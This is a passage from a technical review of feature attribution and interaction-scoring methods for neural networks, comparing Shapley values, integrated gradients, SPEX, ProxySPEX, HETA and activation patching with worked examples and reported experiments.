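Baniecki and colleagues tested meta-attributions on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. They combined four photographs into a grid and paired it with a text naming one to four of the pictured objects. An explanation should link each word to the part of the grid that shows its object. The score, interaction recognition, is the share of the total interaction that falls on correct pairs of words and image patches. Random explanations score 0.25.

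The table shows results for the version CLIP ViT-B/16. FIxLIP and exCLIP are existing methods that score pairs directly.

| Method | 1 object named | 4 objects named |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Meta-attributions of attention scores | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Meta-attributions of Grad-ECLIP | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| FIxLIP | 0.76 | 0.79 |
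| exCLIP | 0.71 | 0.86 |

Attention scores rise from 0.25 to 0.90, but the design of the test largely determines the starting point. A method with one score per patch produces the same map for every word. With four words and four pictures, only one word in four matches any given patch, so such a method scores 0.25 however good its map is. The comparison with FIxLIP and exCLIP is more informative and shows a smaller advantage, 0.90 against 0.79 and 0.86. On a larger model, MetaCLIP-2, the best meta-attributions tied with exCLIP at 0.86. However, the pair methods take much longer to run. Changing how words were removed altered the results by at most 0.05.

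In another experiment, the units were words in a list, such as "cat" and "couch", and the scores used an image generator's activations to locate the named objects in pictures. With an existing method, the map for one word changed when the researchers added other words to the list. Averaging over subsets of the list with Shapley values raised the share of correctly labeled object pixels from 61% to 80% on one set of pictures with several objects. This result supports averaging over contexts more than the directional scores.

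The evidence is weaker for language models. Baniecki and colleagues applied meta-attributions of AttnLRP to Gemma 3 models on 21 prompts. In a prompt about whether a recipe with "honey butter" suited a vegan guest, the interaction between "honey" and "butter" was among the strongest. In general, meta-attributions recovered more of the token pairs that people had marked as interacting than AttnLRP scores alone did.

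This comparison favors meta-attributions. To rank pairs by AttnLRP alone, the researchers added the two tokens' scores, so pairs whose scores had opposite signs ranked low. They chose this rule to expose the weakness of single scores. They describe the study as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts and say a rigorous comparison would also need faithfulness tests, such as inserting or deleting pairs of tokens and measuring how the output changes.

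### Too many scores to read

A prompt of 300 tokens has 44,850 pairs and about 4.5 million groups of three. Nobody could read that many scores, even if calculating them took little computation. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that interactions inherently increase the computation and the mental effort for the user. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that a higher order makes an explanation more exact but longer.

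One option is to score interactions only among the most important units. Dhamdhere and colleagues first used integrated gradients to select a few influential words, then computed pair scores for those. But this can discard the units for which pair scores matter most. In the network that responds to exactly one of two inputs, both inputs score 0 when both are on, so the selection would drop them.

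Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, add that pair scores are hard to interpret even when there are few of them. Suppose "bad" and "awful" each lower a sentiment score by 3, and together they lower it by 4. Their dividend is −4 + 3 + 3 = 2, so an explanation would show a positive score for two negative words. The score correctly shows that the words are partly redundant, but a reader might think the phrase is favorable.

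Archipelago reports fewer and simpler scores. For each pair, it measures the joint effect twice, once with all other units present and once with all others at baseline, and averages the squares. Squaring prevents opposite effects from canceling, so the method would detect the pairs in the function that needs two of three units. It then merges pairs that share a unit, so that the resulting groups don't overlap, and gives each group the score f(group) − f(∅). "Bad" and "awful" together get −4, as a reader would expect. The number of model runs grows with the square of the number of units instead of exponentially.

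Merging also loses information. In the running example, x1 and x2 form one group with a score of 20, which hides the 2 that x1 contributes alone. If many pairs overlap, most of a long prompt could end up in one group. The method also assumes that every important interaction appears when the other units are either all present or all absent.

Baniecki and colleagues suggest starting with one score per unit and looking at the breakdown only for units of interest. For one token in a 300-token prompt, a user then has 299 possible influences to consider instead of all 44,850 pairs. Belahcen and Mussard take a similar approach for groups, showing the size of each joint effect first and then each unit's share of it. Methods such as SPEX and ProxySPEX search directly for the largest interactions in language models, but this yields a short list only if a few interactions account for most of the output.

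## How should a joint effect be divided?

A list of interaction scores avoids dividing joint effects, but for a long input the list is too long to read, so most users still want one number per unit. Researchers disagree about whether those numbers must add up to the change in the target, and those who think they must also disagree about how the units should share a joint effect. In the running example, f = x1 + x1·x2² at (2, 3) with baseline 0, both disputes concern the 18 that appears only when x1 and x2 are both present.

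| Method | x1 | x2 | Pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual effects | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |
| Ablation | 20 | 18 | – | 38 |
| Gradient | 10 | 12 | – | – |
| Gradient×input | 20 | 36 | – | 56 |
| Integrated gradients; LRP with the product as one block | 8 | 12 | – | 20 |
| Path-weighted integrated gradients, g(t) = 2t | 11 | 18 | – | 29 |
| Path that raises x1 first; LRP with x1 held constant | 2 | 18 | – | 20 |
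| Path that raises x2 first; LRP with x2² held constant | 20 | 0 | – | 20 |
| Shapley values; LRP half rule on x1·(x2·x2) | 11 | 9 | – | 20 |
| LRP half rule on (x1·x2)·x2 | 6.5 | 13.5 | – | 20 |
| Dividends, Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap, Sum of Powers | 2 | 0 | 18 | 20 |
| Shapley interaction index | 11 | 9 | 18 | 38 |
| Integrated Hessians | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| Shapley values applied twice | 6.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 20 |
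| Archipelago | – | – | 20 | 20 |

DeepLIFT's rules and the αβ-rule are missing because their scores would depend on which network computes the formula, since they apply to weighted sums followed by a nonlinear function. Among the methods that give each input a single score and whose scores add up to 20, the score of x1 ranges from 2 to 20.

### Fourteen methods as weighted sums

Deng and colleagues describe the methods as differing in their weights. They write the target as a Taylor series around the baseline, a sum whose terms are products of powers of the units' distances from their baseline values, and group the terms by the units they contain. The terms containing only unit i add up to its individual effect, and those containing exactly the units in S add up to the dividend D(S).

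Setting every unit outside a set T to its baseline makes any term that contains one of those units zero, so f(T) equals f(∅) plus the terms whose units all lie in T. The dividends and individual effects are the only numbers for which this holds for every T.

The score of unit i is then

a_i = Σ w(i,j) · ψ(j) + Σ w(i,S) · D(S),

where ψ(j) is the individual effect of unit j, the second sum covers all sets of two or more units, and the weights w depend on the method. Ablation has a weight of 1 for every set that contains i. Shapley values have a weight of 1/|S|. Integrated gradients weights each Taylor term by unit i's share of the exponents.

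Integrated gradients assigns weights to individual Taylor terms, and these don't always translate into weights for dividends. An example is x1·x2² − x1²·x2 at (1, 1) with baseline 0. The target is 0 for all four combinations of present and absent inputs, so every dividend and Shapley value is 0. Integrated gradients gives −1/3 to x1 and 1/3 to x2, and no weight can turn a dividend of 0 into 1/3. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, mention as a limitation that their dividend-based framework doesn't capture this finer level of detail.

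Deng and colleagues checked their formulas for seven of the methods on models trained to recognize handwritten digits. The predicted scores differed from the actual ones by at most 2.69% on average. But the researchers used only terms up to the second order and made each baseline by adding random noise to the input. The check is therefore only weak evidence that the formulas are accurate for distant baselines, such as a black image, where higher-order terms could matter much more.

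### Three principles

Deng and colleagues propose three principles for a faithful method. The Taylor terms behind its scores should leave almost none of the target unexplained (low approximation error). No unit should receive part of an effect it is not involved in (no unrelated allocation). The shares of each effect should add up to exactly that effect (complete allocation).

Their fourteen methods include Grad-CAM, prediction difference, patch occlusion and Deep Taylor. Grad-CAM scores regions of an image using averaged gradients at a late layer. Prediction difference is ablation averaged over several replacement values. Patch occlusion covers a whole patch of an image and gives every pixel in it the resulting change in output. Deep Taylor is equivalent to the z⁺-rule.

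| Methods | Low approximation error | No unrelated allocation | Complete allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input, LRP's ε-rule, Grad-CAM | fail | pass | pass |
| Ablation, prediction difference | pass | pass | fail |
| Patch occlusion | pass | fail | fail |
| αβ-rule, Deep Taylor | pass | fail | pass |
| Integrated gradients, expected gradients, Shapley values, Deep SHAP, DeepLIFT Rescale, DeepLIFT RevealCancel | pass | pass | pass |

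Six methods satisfy all the principles, but the proofs for DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP cover only one layer at a time. Patch occlusion fails the second principle only because it gives each pixel the score of the whole patch. If the patch is treated as the unit, the score is the same as in ordinary ablation.

The principles are stricter than completeness. In the running example, giving all 20 to x2 would satisfy completeness but violate the second principle, because x1 would not be credited with its own effect of 2. But the principles don't determine how to divide the joint effect of 18. Splits of 6 and 12, 9 and 9, or 0 and 18 all satisfy them.

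Deng and colleagues also checked whether methods that satisfy more of the principles do better on two existing tests. Methods that satisfy all three usually predicted the effect of changes to the input better, and they were slightly better on average at locating objects in photographs. Deng and colleagues caution that neither test shows whether a method allocates interactions correctly, and that satisfying all three principles doesn't make a method ideal.

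### Does gradient×input ignore interactions?

According to Deng and colleagues, gradient×input fails the first principle because it uses only first-order Taylor terms and omits the rest, including the interactions. The running example seems to show the opposite, since the scores of 20 and 36 together include the joint effect of 18 three times.

The two claims refer to expansions around different points. At the baseline, where both inputs are 0, the slopes of f are 1 and 0, so the first-order terms are 2·1 = 2 and 3·0 = 0. A method that used only these terms would indeed leave out the 18. But gradient×input takes its slopes at the actual input, where they are 10 and 12. If d1 and d2 are the distances from (2, 3), the expansion around that point is

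f = 20 + 10·d1 + 12·d2 + 2·d2² + 6·d1·d2 + d1·d2².

At the baseline, d1 is −2 and d2 is −3, so the terms after the first are −20, −36, 18, 36 and −18. Reversing their signs gives the rise from the baseline to the input:

20 = 20 + 36 − 18 − 36 + 18.

The first two numbers are the gradient×input scores. The third, −18, corrects for the curvature of f in x2 alone. The last two are the joint terms, which together add another −18. Gradient×input omits both corrections, so its total is 56 instead of 20. Because it leaves out interactions measured from the input, it overcounts those measured from the baseline.

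In their proofs, Deng and colleagues expand around the input for gradient×input but around the baseline for ablation and integrated gradients, so their table of principles compares methods using different expansions. Under the baseline expansion, gradient×input gives each unit every term that contains it, multiplied by the unit's exponent in that term. It then omits no terms and satisfies the first principle, but fails complete allocation, as ablation does.

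*A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the framework, uses an expansion around the input and lists both gradient×input and ablation as methods without interactions. This is also consistent, because measured from the input, the effect of x1 alone is 20 and the effect of x2 alone is 36 − 18 = 18, which are the ablation scores. So ablation ignores joint effects if we start with everything present and switch units off, but counts them in full if we start from the baseline and switch units on.

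### AND and OR

An AND gate outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. As polynomials, AND is x1·x2 and OR is x1 + x2 − x1·x2. (Integrated gradients would be undefined at (1, 1) if we wrote OR as max(x1, x2).) The average of the two inputs, (x1 + x2)/2, is a useful comparison because it has no interaction. At (1, 1) all three functions output 1, and with baseline 0 the scores are:

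| Score | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual effects | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Ablation | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Gradient×input | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Dividend of the pair | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients assign 1/2 to each input for all three functions. But removing one input lowers the output to 0 for AND, leaves it at 1 for OR and lowers it to 1/2 for the average.

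Ablation gives different scores for all three functions, but it scores both inputs of an OR gate 0, as it would for a function that ignores both inputs. Individual effects have this problem with an AND gate, where neither input has an effect when the other is absent.

Comparing the ablation total with the actual change in output partly solves this problem. The change is 1 for both AND and OR, but the total is 2 for AND and 0 for OR. In general, the total minus the change equals the sum of (|S| − 1)·D(S) over all sets S of two or more units, where D(S) is the dividend of S. A large difference in either direction therefore indicates joint effects, but a small one doesn't rule them out, because with many units positive and negative dividends can cancel.

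The dividend shows whether the inputs need each other (+1), duplicate each other (−1) or act separately (0). It doesn't show what either input does alone, since x1 + x1·x2 also has a dividend of +1. The dividend and the individual effects together determine the output for every combination of present and absent inputs, but not for values in between. Integrated gradients also uses the values in between, so it gives different attributions for x1·x2 and x1·x2² at (1, 1).

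### Must the scores add up?

Interpretability researchers have debated completeness online, though both sides say they are not very confident. Some argue that nobody needs completeness and that no sensible rule for assigning credit satisfies it, whether in neural networks or in general. Others reply that scores must be normalized or bounded in some way to count as attributions.

Many rules satisfy completeness, so the first position makes sense only as a claim that all of them are arbitrary. That claim seems too strong for the AND gate, where the two inputs play the same role and an equal split is the obvious choice. It is more plausible for x1·x2², because the function's values with each input on or off favor no particular split, and the exponents depend on how someone recorded the data.

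The second position treats boundedness and completeness as one property. If the target is a probability, every ablation score lies between −1 and 1, even though the scores need not sum to the change in output from the baseline. Complete scores, which do sum to that change, can be very large if they cancel. For example, the function x1 − x2 at (1000, 999) with baseline 0 has an output of 1 and scores of 1000 and −999.

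Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a better argument for completeness, which is that it lets a score of 8 mean that the unit contributed 8 to the change in the target. They trace the requirement to cost sharing, where the shares must cover the whole bill. That reason doesn't apply directly to a model's output, but a lender explaining why an applicant's risk score is 20 points above average may still want reasons that account for all 20. But a score has this meaning only relative to a rule for dividing joint effects.

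*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) makes the main published case against completeness. It considers users who want to know how a model responds when one feature changes near its actual value, such as whether a higher income would improve a loan applicant's chances. Its theorem covers any method that is complete and that, in a model without interactions, scores each feature by its own part of the model. Shapley values and integrated gradients both meet these conditions.

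The proof shows that a model can have any chosen behavior near the input and still receive any chosen score, because its behavior farther away can be set to produce that score. The proof requires only that the class of models include simple piecewise linear functions, which neural networks can represent, and that the baseline extend beyond the neighborhood of the input. So no way of interpreting the score can guarantee a better trade-off between false alarms and missed cases than random guessing.

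The problem arises even for functions of one input. Both x and 3x − 2x² rise from 0 to 1 as x goes from a baseline of 0 to 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. But their gradients at x = 1 are 1 and −1, which show that raising x slightly would raise the first output and lower the second.

The example contains no joint effect, so changing how joint effects are divided would not help. Dropping completeness would not be enough either, because ablation also gives both functions a score of 1. The more basic problem is the comparison with a distant baseline, which Bilodeau and colleagues identify as a second cause of the failure.

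The theorem concerns the worst case, but the paper's experiments support the same conclusion. The experiments used networks trained on eight standard data sets and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction. Shapley values and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether a higher value would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Gradients and two other local methods sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to random guessing on images.

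A Shapley value near zero doesn't show that a feature has no effect, because a positive individual effect and a negative share of an interaction can cancel. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a clinical-trial analysis that drew this conclusion about the effect of certain eligibility criteria on a measure of patient survival. But the theorem doesn't make complete scores useless for dividing the difference from a baseline, which is a separate task from predicting the effect of a small change. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task first, and find that running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can then work better than complex attribution methods.

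### Choosing a rule for the purpose

Fumagalli and colleagues arrange scores by how much of the interactions they include. A pure effect includes none, a partial effect includes a share, and a full effect includes all of them. For single units, the pure effect is the individual effect, the partial effect is the Shapley value, and the full effect is the ablation score.

A word's pure, partial and full effects can differ even in sign. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", which raised its output from 0.54 at the baseline to 0.81. The word "but" had a negative pure effect because it made the text look more negative on its own, but its partial and full effects were positive because it had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable". Both the pure and full effects are correct, but the pure effect describes the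 word in isolation, while the full effect describes what deleting it from this sentence would do.

Fumagalli and colleagues found a similar gap in a model of California house prices, where they measured how much each feature contributed to the variation in predictions. Median income had almost no pure effect but a strong full effect, mainly through interactions with latitude and longitude. An analyst selecting features by their pure effects would have dropped median income.

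Ablation is therefore the right choice for predicting the effect of removing one unit. To predict the effect of removing several, an analyst should remove them together, because adding their separate scores would overstate the effect for AND and miss it for OR. Individual effects show what a unit can do without the others. Both methods need only two evaluations of the target per unit, far fewer than exact Shapley values require. Only a separate interaction score directly shows whether units cooperate or duplicate each other.

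Users need a rule for dividing joint effects when they want one number per unit and want those numbers to add up to the whole change. Shapley values suit units that are either present or absent, such as words, and integrated gradients suits quantities that can increase gradually together, such as doses. If the units actually arrive in a known order, that order can determine how to divide the effect. For example, if x1 is already in place when someone adds x2, x2 is responsible for the whole increase of 18.

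For image classifiers, Deng and colleagues suggest that Shapley values may be better than integrated gradients, which they say favors bright pixels. Whether it does depends on the function. For the product x1·x2, integrated gradients gives the two pixels equal shares however bright they are. For (x1 + x2)³ at (3, 1) with baseline 0, the joint effect is 36, and integrated gradients gives 21 to x1 and 15 to x2. The larger share for x1 is a bias if the inputs are pixel values, but reasonable if they are doses of the same drug.

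## How much do interactions matter in large language models?

Separate interaction scores are worth reading only if one score per unit misses a substantial part of what a model does. To test this, researchers mask random parts of an input, run the model on each masked version and measure how well the scores predict the outputs. They report this as R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average output.

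A high R² for single scores doesn't mean that joint effects are small. In the running example, the target is 0 with neither unit, 2 with only x1, 0 with x2 alone and 20 with both. The best formula with one score per unit starts at −4.5, adds 11 if x1 is present and adds 9 if x2 is present. Its R² is 0.71, even though 18 of the 20 comes from the joint effect. The Shapley values are also 11 and 9, but completeness makes them start from 0, and their R² is only 0.43. Part of a difference in R² between two methods may therefore come from the starting point and not from interactions.

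### How SPEX searches for interactions

Methods that score every pair or triple of units become impractical beyond about 20 units. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) extended the search to about 1,000 units by assuming that only a few interactions are large and that each involves few units.

SPEX treats the target as a function f(S) of the set S of units left unmasked. For generated text, the target measures how probable the model finds its original response. SPEX then writes the function as a Fourier sum:

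f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S ∩ T| · F(T), summed over every set T.

The coefficient F(T) enters with a plus sign if S contains an even number of T's units and a minus sign if it contains an odd number. In the running example, the coefficients are 5.5 for the empty set, −5.5 for x1, −4.5 for x2 and 4.5 for the pair. They contain the same information as the dividends:

D(T) = (−2)^|T| · Σ F(U), summed over every U that contains T.

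For the pair, this gives 4 · 4.5 = 18. Kang and colleagues prefer Fourier coefficients because small random variations in the output stay small in them, whereas the alternating sums used to compute dividends can amplify these variations.

There are 2ⁿ coefficients, so SPEX has to find the large ones without calculating the rest:

1. It runs the model on 256 masks built from a random pattern. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs sorts all the coefficients into 256 sums. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient.
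2. It flips a chosen group of units in all 256 masks, masking those that were present and restoring those that were masked, and runs the model again. F(T) changes sign if the group contains an odd number of T's units. The sign changes across several groups therefore reveal which units belong to T.
3. It chooses the groups with an error-correcting code of the kind engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels. About 5·log₂(n) groups are enough, and the code tolerates some wrong signs.
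4. It repeats the process with two more random patterns. A coefficient identified in one pattern can be removed from the sums in the others, which may isolate further coefficients.

SPEX needs about 3 · 256 · 5 · log₂(n) runs for n units, or roughly 25,000 for 100 units and 38,000 for 1,000. By comparison, 100 units have about 75 million sets of five. SPEX can fail if the large interactions are not sparse.

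Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on movie reviews and two question-answering datasets, using 10,000 random masks per input. On long inputs, SPEX predicted the outputs up to about 20% better than methods with one score per unit. On short inputs, existing interaction indices did about as well, but their running time grew rapidly with length. In HotpotQA, one of the question-answering datasets, people labeled the sentences needed to answer each question. In one 128-sentence example, the strongest three-way interaction that SPEX found consisted of exactly the three labeled sentences.

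*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) also reports that interactions are sparse. It finds that an input usually has 50 to 150 of them, and that these closely match the model's outputs on masked versions of the input. But how sparse a model looks depends on how the analyst describes its interactions. The paper's method divides the output into AND and OR effects to keep the list of interactions short. An OR of ten units is one item on that list but has 1,023 nonzero dividends.

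### ProxySPEX and hierarchy

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduced the number of runs by using a second regularity, which they call hierarchy. When a set has a large coefficient, its subsets tend to have large coefficients too. They listed the sets with the largest coefficients for 20 examples each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. When they removed one unit at a time from each set, the smaller set was also on the list in more than 80% of cases on average.

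Part of this hierarchy comes from the Fourier representation. Suppose the output is 1 if three units are all present and 0 otherwise. This function has a single dividend but eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for every subset of the units. Hierarchy among coefficients is useful for finding interactions, but it doesn't show that the smaller sets have effects of their own.

ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees, an ensemble of small decision trees, to predict the outputs. It then calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keeps the largest. About 200 were enough in two of the tasks. Trees suit hierarchical functions because they split on one unit at a time. In the running example, a tree would first split on x1 and then, where x1 is present, on x2. Its three leaves, with values 0, 2 and 20, reproduce the whole function. But if the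 output is 1 only when exactly one of two units is present, neither unit improves the predictions as a first split, so a tree may never find the interaction. In Butler and colleagues' simulations, boosted trees did indeed do poorly on functions without hierarchy.

They compared ProxySPEX with SPEX and with LASSO, a regression that gives each unit one score and sets small scores to zero. They chose LASSO as the baseline because SHAP had performed much worse in the earlier experiments, with an R² below 0.

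| Dataset | Task | Units per input |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Classify movie reviews | 256–512 words |
| HotpotQA | Combine facts from several articles | 64–128 sentences |
| DROP | Count, add or sort facts in a passage | 256–512 words |
| MS-COCO | Match images with captions | 60–85 image patches and words |

Only the experiments on HotpotQA and DROP used generative language models, both from the Llama 3 family. The paper lists their size as 8 billion parameters in the main text but 3 billion in the appendix. The experiments on the other two datasets used DistilBERT and CLIP. The number of runs ranged from 2·n·log₂(n) to 8·n·log₂(n), or about 4,900 to 19,700 for an input of 300 words.

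Across the datasets, ProxySPEX predicted masked outputs about 15% to 25% better than LASSO. The gap widened with more runs because LASSO stopped improving. ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs on the sentiment and captioning tasks. Removing the units ProxySPEX selected also changed the output over 20% more than removing the units LASSO selected.

If the 20% improvement is a ratio, one score per unit already achieves about five sixths of ProxySPEX's R². LASSO also did well against SPEX, which was competitive only with many runs. In tests that removed the units each method ranked highest, SPEX beat LASSO only on movie reviews. A user limited to a few thousand runs may therefore do better with single scores than with a search for interactions that needs more data.

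### Pruning attention heads

Butler and colleagues also treated attention heads as units. They removed heads from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about US history. They studied three groups of layers, at the beginning, middle and end of the model, each with 96 heads. For each group, they tested 5,000 random subsets of heads on 120 questions, then used ProxySPEX or LASSO to decide which heads to keep.

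On the remaining 111 questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with LASSO at every number of heads tested. They also beat the best of 5,000 randomly chosen subsets. *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that pruning with ProxySPEX can improve the model's accuracy. This test is more practical than predicting masked outputs, but it covers only one subject and one model, and a single question changes accuracy by 0.9 percentage points.

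Heads in the early layers contributed mostly independently. Interactions were larger in later layers, especially between heads in the same layer. The experiment's design may partly explain this. When the researchers removed heads from a layer, they scaled up the remaining ones to compensate, so removing one head changed the effect of the others. But they did the same in the early layers, where interactions stayed small, so the scaling alone doesn't explain the increase.

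### Better estimates from proxies

A model that predicts masked outputs well may still give inaccurate interaction scores. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) measured the error in the scores themselves. Banzhaf interactions average a group's joint effect over all subsets of the other units, giving each subset equal weight.

Their method, ProxySHAP, also trains boosted trees on masked outputs, but calculates interactions directly from the leaves. Each leaf applies when certain units are present and others are absent, and a formula gives its contribution to any interaction. This avoids calculating Fourier coefficients, whose number can grow exponentially with the depth of the trees. ProxySHAP can then correct for the trees' errors, as RegressionMSR does for Shapley values.

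Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and the regression method KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. The correction helped mainly with fewer than 30 units. For larger inputs, it could add more noise than it removed, especially for groups of three or more. Many of the models explained were boosted trees, which could favor a tree-based method, but ProxySHAP also had lower errors on transformers and other models.

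A linear regression with interaction terms was often competitive with the trees and sometimes better, but the number of terms grows too quickly for it to be practical on long inputs. For a short prompt, an analyst may not need trees. These results show that measuring interactions now takes less computation, but they don't show how large interactions are in language models.

### Second derivatives in language models

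Another approach uses the Hessian. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, applied it to language models with up to 70 billion parameters. A token's HETA score is

M · (β·S + γ·I),

where M measures the flow of attention from the token to the predicted word, S measures curvature, I is the change in the predicted probabilities when the token is masked, and β and γ are weights, both set to 0.5.

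Pramanik and colleagues present the curvature term as a way to capture interactions, but it uses only second derivatives with respect to the token's own embedding, so it leaves out the terms that link two tokens. For the product x1·x2, the second derivative with respect to each input alone is 0, although the whole output is a joint effect. Other tokens can change the term, because they affect the curvature at the actual input, but it can't show which tokens interact.

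HETA did much better than other methods on a test that perturbs tokens according to their scores. With GPT-J on one dataset, it scored 10.3, compared with 2.05 for the next best method. Removing any of its three components, including curvature, lowered its performance. This is evidence that using curvature gives a better single score for each token, but it isn't evidence for reporting interactions. HETA also needs more time and memory than simpler methods.

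### Where single scores are enough

How much interactions matter also depends on which units an analyst examines. Gong and colleagues found large joint effects among the attention heads that help GPT-2 small choose between two names, but the effects of a random set of the same number of heads were approximately additive. The components responsible for a particular behavior can therefore have non-additive effects even when the model looks additive on average.

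How much interactions matter also depends on how much the two prompts being compared differ. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by their effects alone and by their effects with the rest of the model active. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. For prompts that differed more, the correlation fell as low as 0.10. Small changes limit joint effects, so a single score per head can work well for a slight edit but fail when much of the prompt changes.

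*Perturbation Probing* (2026) argues for adding up the scores of individual neurons. It measured interactions in 184 pairs of important neurons in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 pairs in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The summed interactions correlated only weakly (0.20 and 0.18) with how far the single-neuron scores fell short, and the paper concludes that the interactions are mostly noise. But the test used 16 prompts, too few to rule out a much stronger relationship.

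*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 1,024 subsets of ten GPT-2 small heads and found clear cooperation and overlap between heads. One head had both the strongest cooperation, with a second head, and the strongest overlap, with a third. A single score for that head would hide both relationships.

### Beyond masked inputs

Random masks usually remove about half the units. For a 300-word prompt, nearly every test input has between 125 and 175 words left, so R² mostly measures how well an explanation predicts the output when about half the words are missing. It doesn't measure how well the explanation predicts the effect of removing one or two words from the full prompt. Even in the running example, the best formula with single scores predicts 15.5 for the full input instead of 20.

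Masking may also create some interactions. If a sentence becomes unreadable when either of two words is missing, those words will appear to interact even if the model rarely relies on their combination in normal text.

Replacing words with synonyms avoids much of this problem. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a puzzle in which a runaway trolley is heading away from five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors to the two occurrences of "trolley", whereas SPEX found a four-way interaction between those two words, "pulling" and "lever". Butler and colleagues (2026) report that replacing "trolley" with words such as "tram" made little difference, but replacing all four words reduced the error rate to nearly zero.

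The result supports SPEX's explanation over SHAP's on readable text. The evidence would be stronger with a test that replaced only "pulling" and "lever", because those two replacements might produce the whole improvement even if "trolley" stayed in the text.

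## Do scores for internal units match the effect of changing them?

A user can check the score of a word by rewriting the prompt, as with the trolley puzzle. For an attention head, researchers can instead overwrite its activation while the model runs and see how the target changes, which is called activation patching. Patching many units is slow, so researchers try to predict the results with faster methods.

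### Activation patching

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ in a controlled way. For one task in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) use sentences like the earlier one about Mary and John, which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". The contrast prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely completions. The target is the difference between the two names' logits. The researchers run the model on the contrast prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the original prompt, replace one unit's activation with the saved value, let the later layers recompute, and record how much the difference changes.

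This is ablation with the unit's value on the contrast prompt as the baseline. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) reports one argument for this baseline, which is that the model actually produces such values, whereas it may never produce a zero. But the contrast prompt also determines what the test measures. If it swaps in a random name, the test finds units that push the output toward Mary over a random name, which may not be the units that push it toward Mary over John.

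The effect of a patch also depends on its direction. Suppose x1 and x2 in the running example are the activations of two internal units, with values 2 and 3 on the original prompt and 0 and 0 on the contrast prompt. Overwriting one unit in the original run with its contrast activation gives the ablation scores, 20 and 18. Inserting one original activation into the contrast run gives the individual effects, 2 and 0. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) describe the second direction as a test of whether a unit is sufficient for the behavior rather than necessary. The rest of this section uses the first direction unless otherwise noted.

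Activation patching can also mislead, especially when researchers patch a direction in a layer instead of a whole activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how. Suppose a layer has two neurons. The first is 0 on the original prompt and 2 on the contrast prompt, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second affects the target but is 0 on both prompts. Patching either neuron alone leaves the target unchanged. Patching the direction that weights them equally turns (0, 0) into (1, 1), which activates the second neuron and changes the target, even though that neuron does not differ between the prompts.

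The main drawback is the compute required, because every unit needs its own forward pass on every prompt. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from 2022. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its components.

### Attribution patching and its errors

Let F(a) be the target as a function of one unit's activation, with the prompt fixed and later layers recomputed. If the activation is a on the original prompt and a′ on the contrast prompt, the Taylor series gives the effect of the patch as

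F(a′) − F(a) = (a′ − a) · F′(a) + ½ · (a′ − a)² · F″(a) + …

Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, keeps only the first term:

(a′ − a) · ∂F/∂a, with the slope taken on the original prompt.

When a unit consists of several numbers, such as an attention head's output, its score is the sum of the products for each number. Two forward passes give the activations and one backward pass gives the slopes, so three passes are enough to score every unit.

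Attribution patching is gradient×input applied to activations, so in the running example it predicts drops of 20 and 36. The first is exact because f is linear in x1, but the second is twice the true drop of 18.

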